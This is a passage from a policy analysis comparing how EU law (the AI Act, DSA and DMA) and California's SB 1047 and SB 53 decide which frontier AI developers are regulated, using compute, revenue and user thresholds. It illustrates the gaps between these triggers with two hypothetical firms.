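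Having two laws merely adds duties if the same people must answer the same questions about the same product twice. A second assessment is useful if one team tests whether the model can manipulate a person and another studies how many people it reaches and whom it affects. The joint assessment that Hacker and colleagues favour seems better than abolishing one of the triggers, because a company with only a model or only a platform would still need its own rules.

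### California's combined trigger

Lawmakers can also combine several measures in one trigger. A trigger that requires companies to meet every condition covers fewer of them than one that requires them to meet any one condition.

California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, shows how requiring a model to meet two conditions can change a threshold over time. Critics objected that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover more and more ordinary models as computation became cheaper, so an amendment added that the computation used in training must also have cost at least $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to meet both conditions. If prices fell by a factor of 1.35 a year, it would have needed about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP two years later. The cost condition would thus have raised the compute threshold without any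 new decision, and increasingly capable models would have fallen below it as training methods improved.

California's next attempt became law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, passed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It has two levels:

| Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| **Frontier developer:** has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents |
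| **Large frontier developer:** also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments |

The revenue condition exempts a small developer with a very large model from the most demanding duties, but not from all of them. This compromise is reasonable for paperwork that a company with 50 employees might struggle to produce. It is harder to justify for safety measures, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's.

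SB 53 is also a much lighter law than the AI Act. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the AI Act's maximum fines rise with a company's turnover. Its training compute threshold is ten times higher, so a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP triggers the EU's presumption but falls outside the Californian law.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts three US states with laws requiring safety frameworks from frontier developers. Congress could override these laws. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a burst of federal activity in June 2026, including a White House executive order, a bipartisan draft bill and OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework. No federal law appears to have replaced California's SB 53 by early December.

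ARI also writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, developers in California face undisclosed federal criteria as well as the state's published threshold. A published threshold, even an imperfect one, lets a company know in advance whether a rule applies to it.

### Combining tests in EU law

EU law already combines triggers. The DMA's numerical test requires a company to meet all three of its conditions on money, users and time, although either turnover or market value can satisfy the money condition. The AI Act lets the Commission weigh compute, benchmarks and reach together when it designates a model, but gives no formula for doing so.

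Hacker and colleagues want the AI Act to separate the definition of systemic risk from the choice of who has to manage it. They suggest basing that choice on compute, benchmark scores, the model's release date or the provider's size.

Making provider size a condition for the EU's stricter duties would be a large change. Under a revenue test like California's, a start-up with little revenue could train one of the most powerful models and avoid those duties. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring every provider above the compute threshold to test its models, and using size only to decide how much a provider must document.

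Heim and Koessler suggest two other combinations. Combining compute with capability evaluations would help find the most capable models, and combining it with user numbers would help find the most widely used. They would keep compute as the first step in both cases because the other information becomes available later. The Council's November 2023 compromise had also used compute and business users, so the second combination would partly revive an idea negotiators had already considered.

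### Two firms under seven triggers

Two hypothetical companies show how much the choice of trigger matters. Alder, a research start-up with 80 employees, has trained a model using 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It spends $400 million of its investors' money a year on AI and has $40 million in revenue. Its chatbot has a million monthly users in the EU.

Birch runs a search engine with an AI assistant and operates in ten member states. In each of the last three years, it has had 70 million monthly users and 20,000 business users in the EU, and an EU turnover of €9 billion. Its own model took only 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and it spends $300 million a year on AI.

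| Trigger | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP (AI Act presumption) | Covered | Not covered |
| Search engine with at least 45 million EU users (DSA) | Not covered | Covered |
| Turnover, users and time (DMA presumption) | Not covered | Covered |
| More than $1 billion a year on AI development (Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample) | Not covered | Not covered |
| More than 10^26 FLOP **and** $500 million in revenue (SB 53's heavier duties) | Not covered | Not covered |
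| More than 10^25 FLOP **and** 45 million EU users | Not covered | Not covered |
| More than 10^25 FLOP **or** 45 million EU users | Covered | Covered |

Alder has the more dangerous model, but it falls outside every trigger that requires money or a large audience. It would still have the lighter duties under SB 53. If Alder's revenue passed $500 million in 2027, the heavier duties would start in 2028, even if the model had not changed.

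The "or" trigger covers both companies, but a single set of duties would suit neither. Birch might have to test whether a weak model can help with biological weapons, while Alder might have to publish an archive of advertisements for its small audience. The EU's three laws work like an "or" trigger that attaches different duties to each condition. Alder has to manage what its model can do, and Birch has to manage its effects on the public and its treatment of other businesses.

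Now suppose Birch replaces its own model with Alder's. Birch's assistant then has both a powerful model and 70 million users, but a trigger that requires both from the same company still covers neither firm, because Alder has only a million users of its own and Birch did not train the model. To close this gap, a combined trigger would have to count everyone who uses Alder's model through other companies' products, and Alder would need Birch's user figures to know whether the law applied to it.
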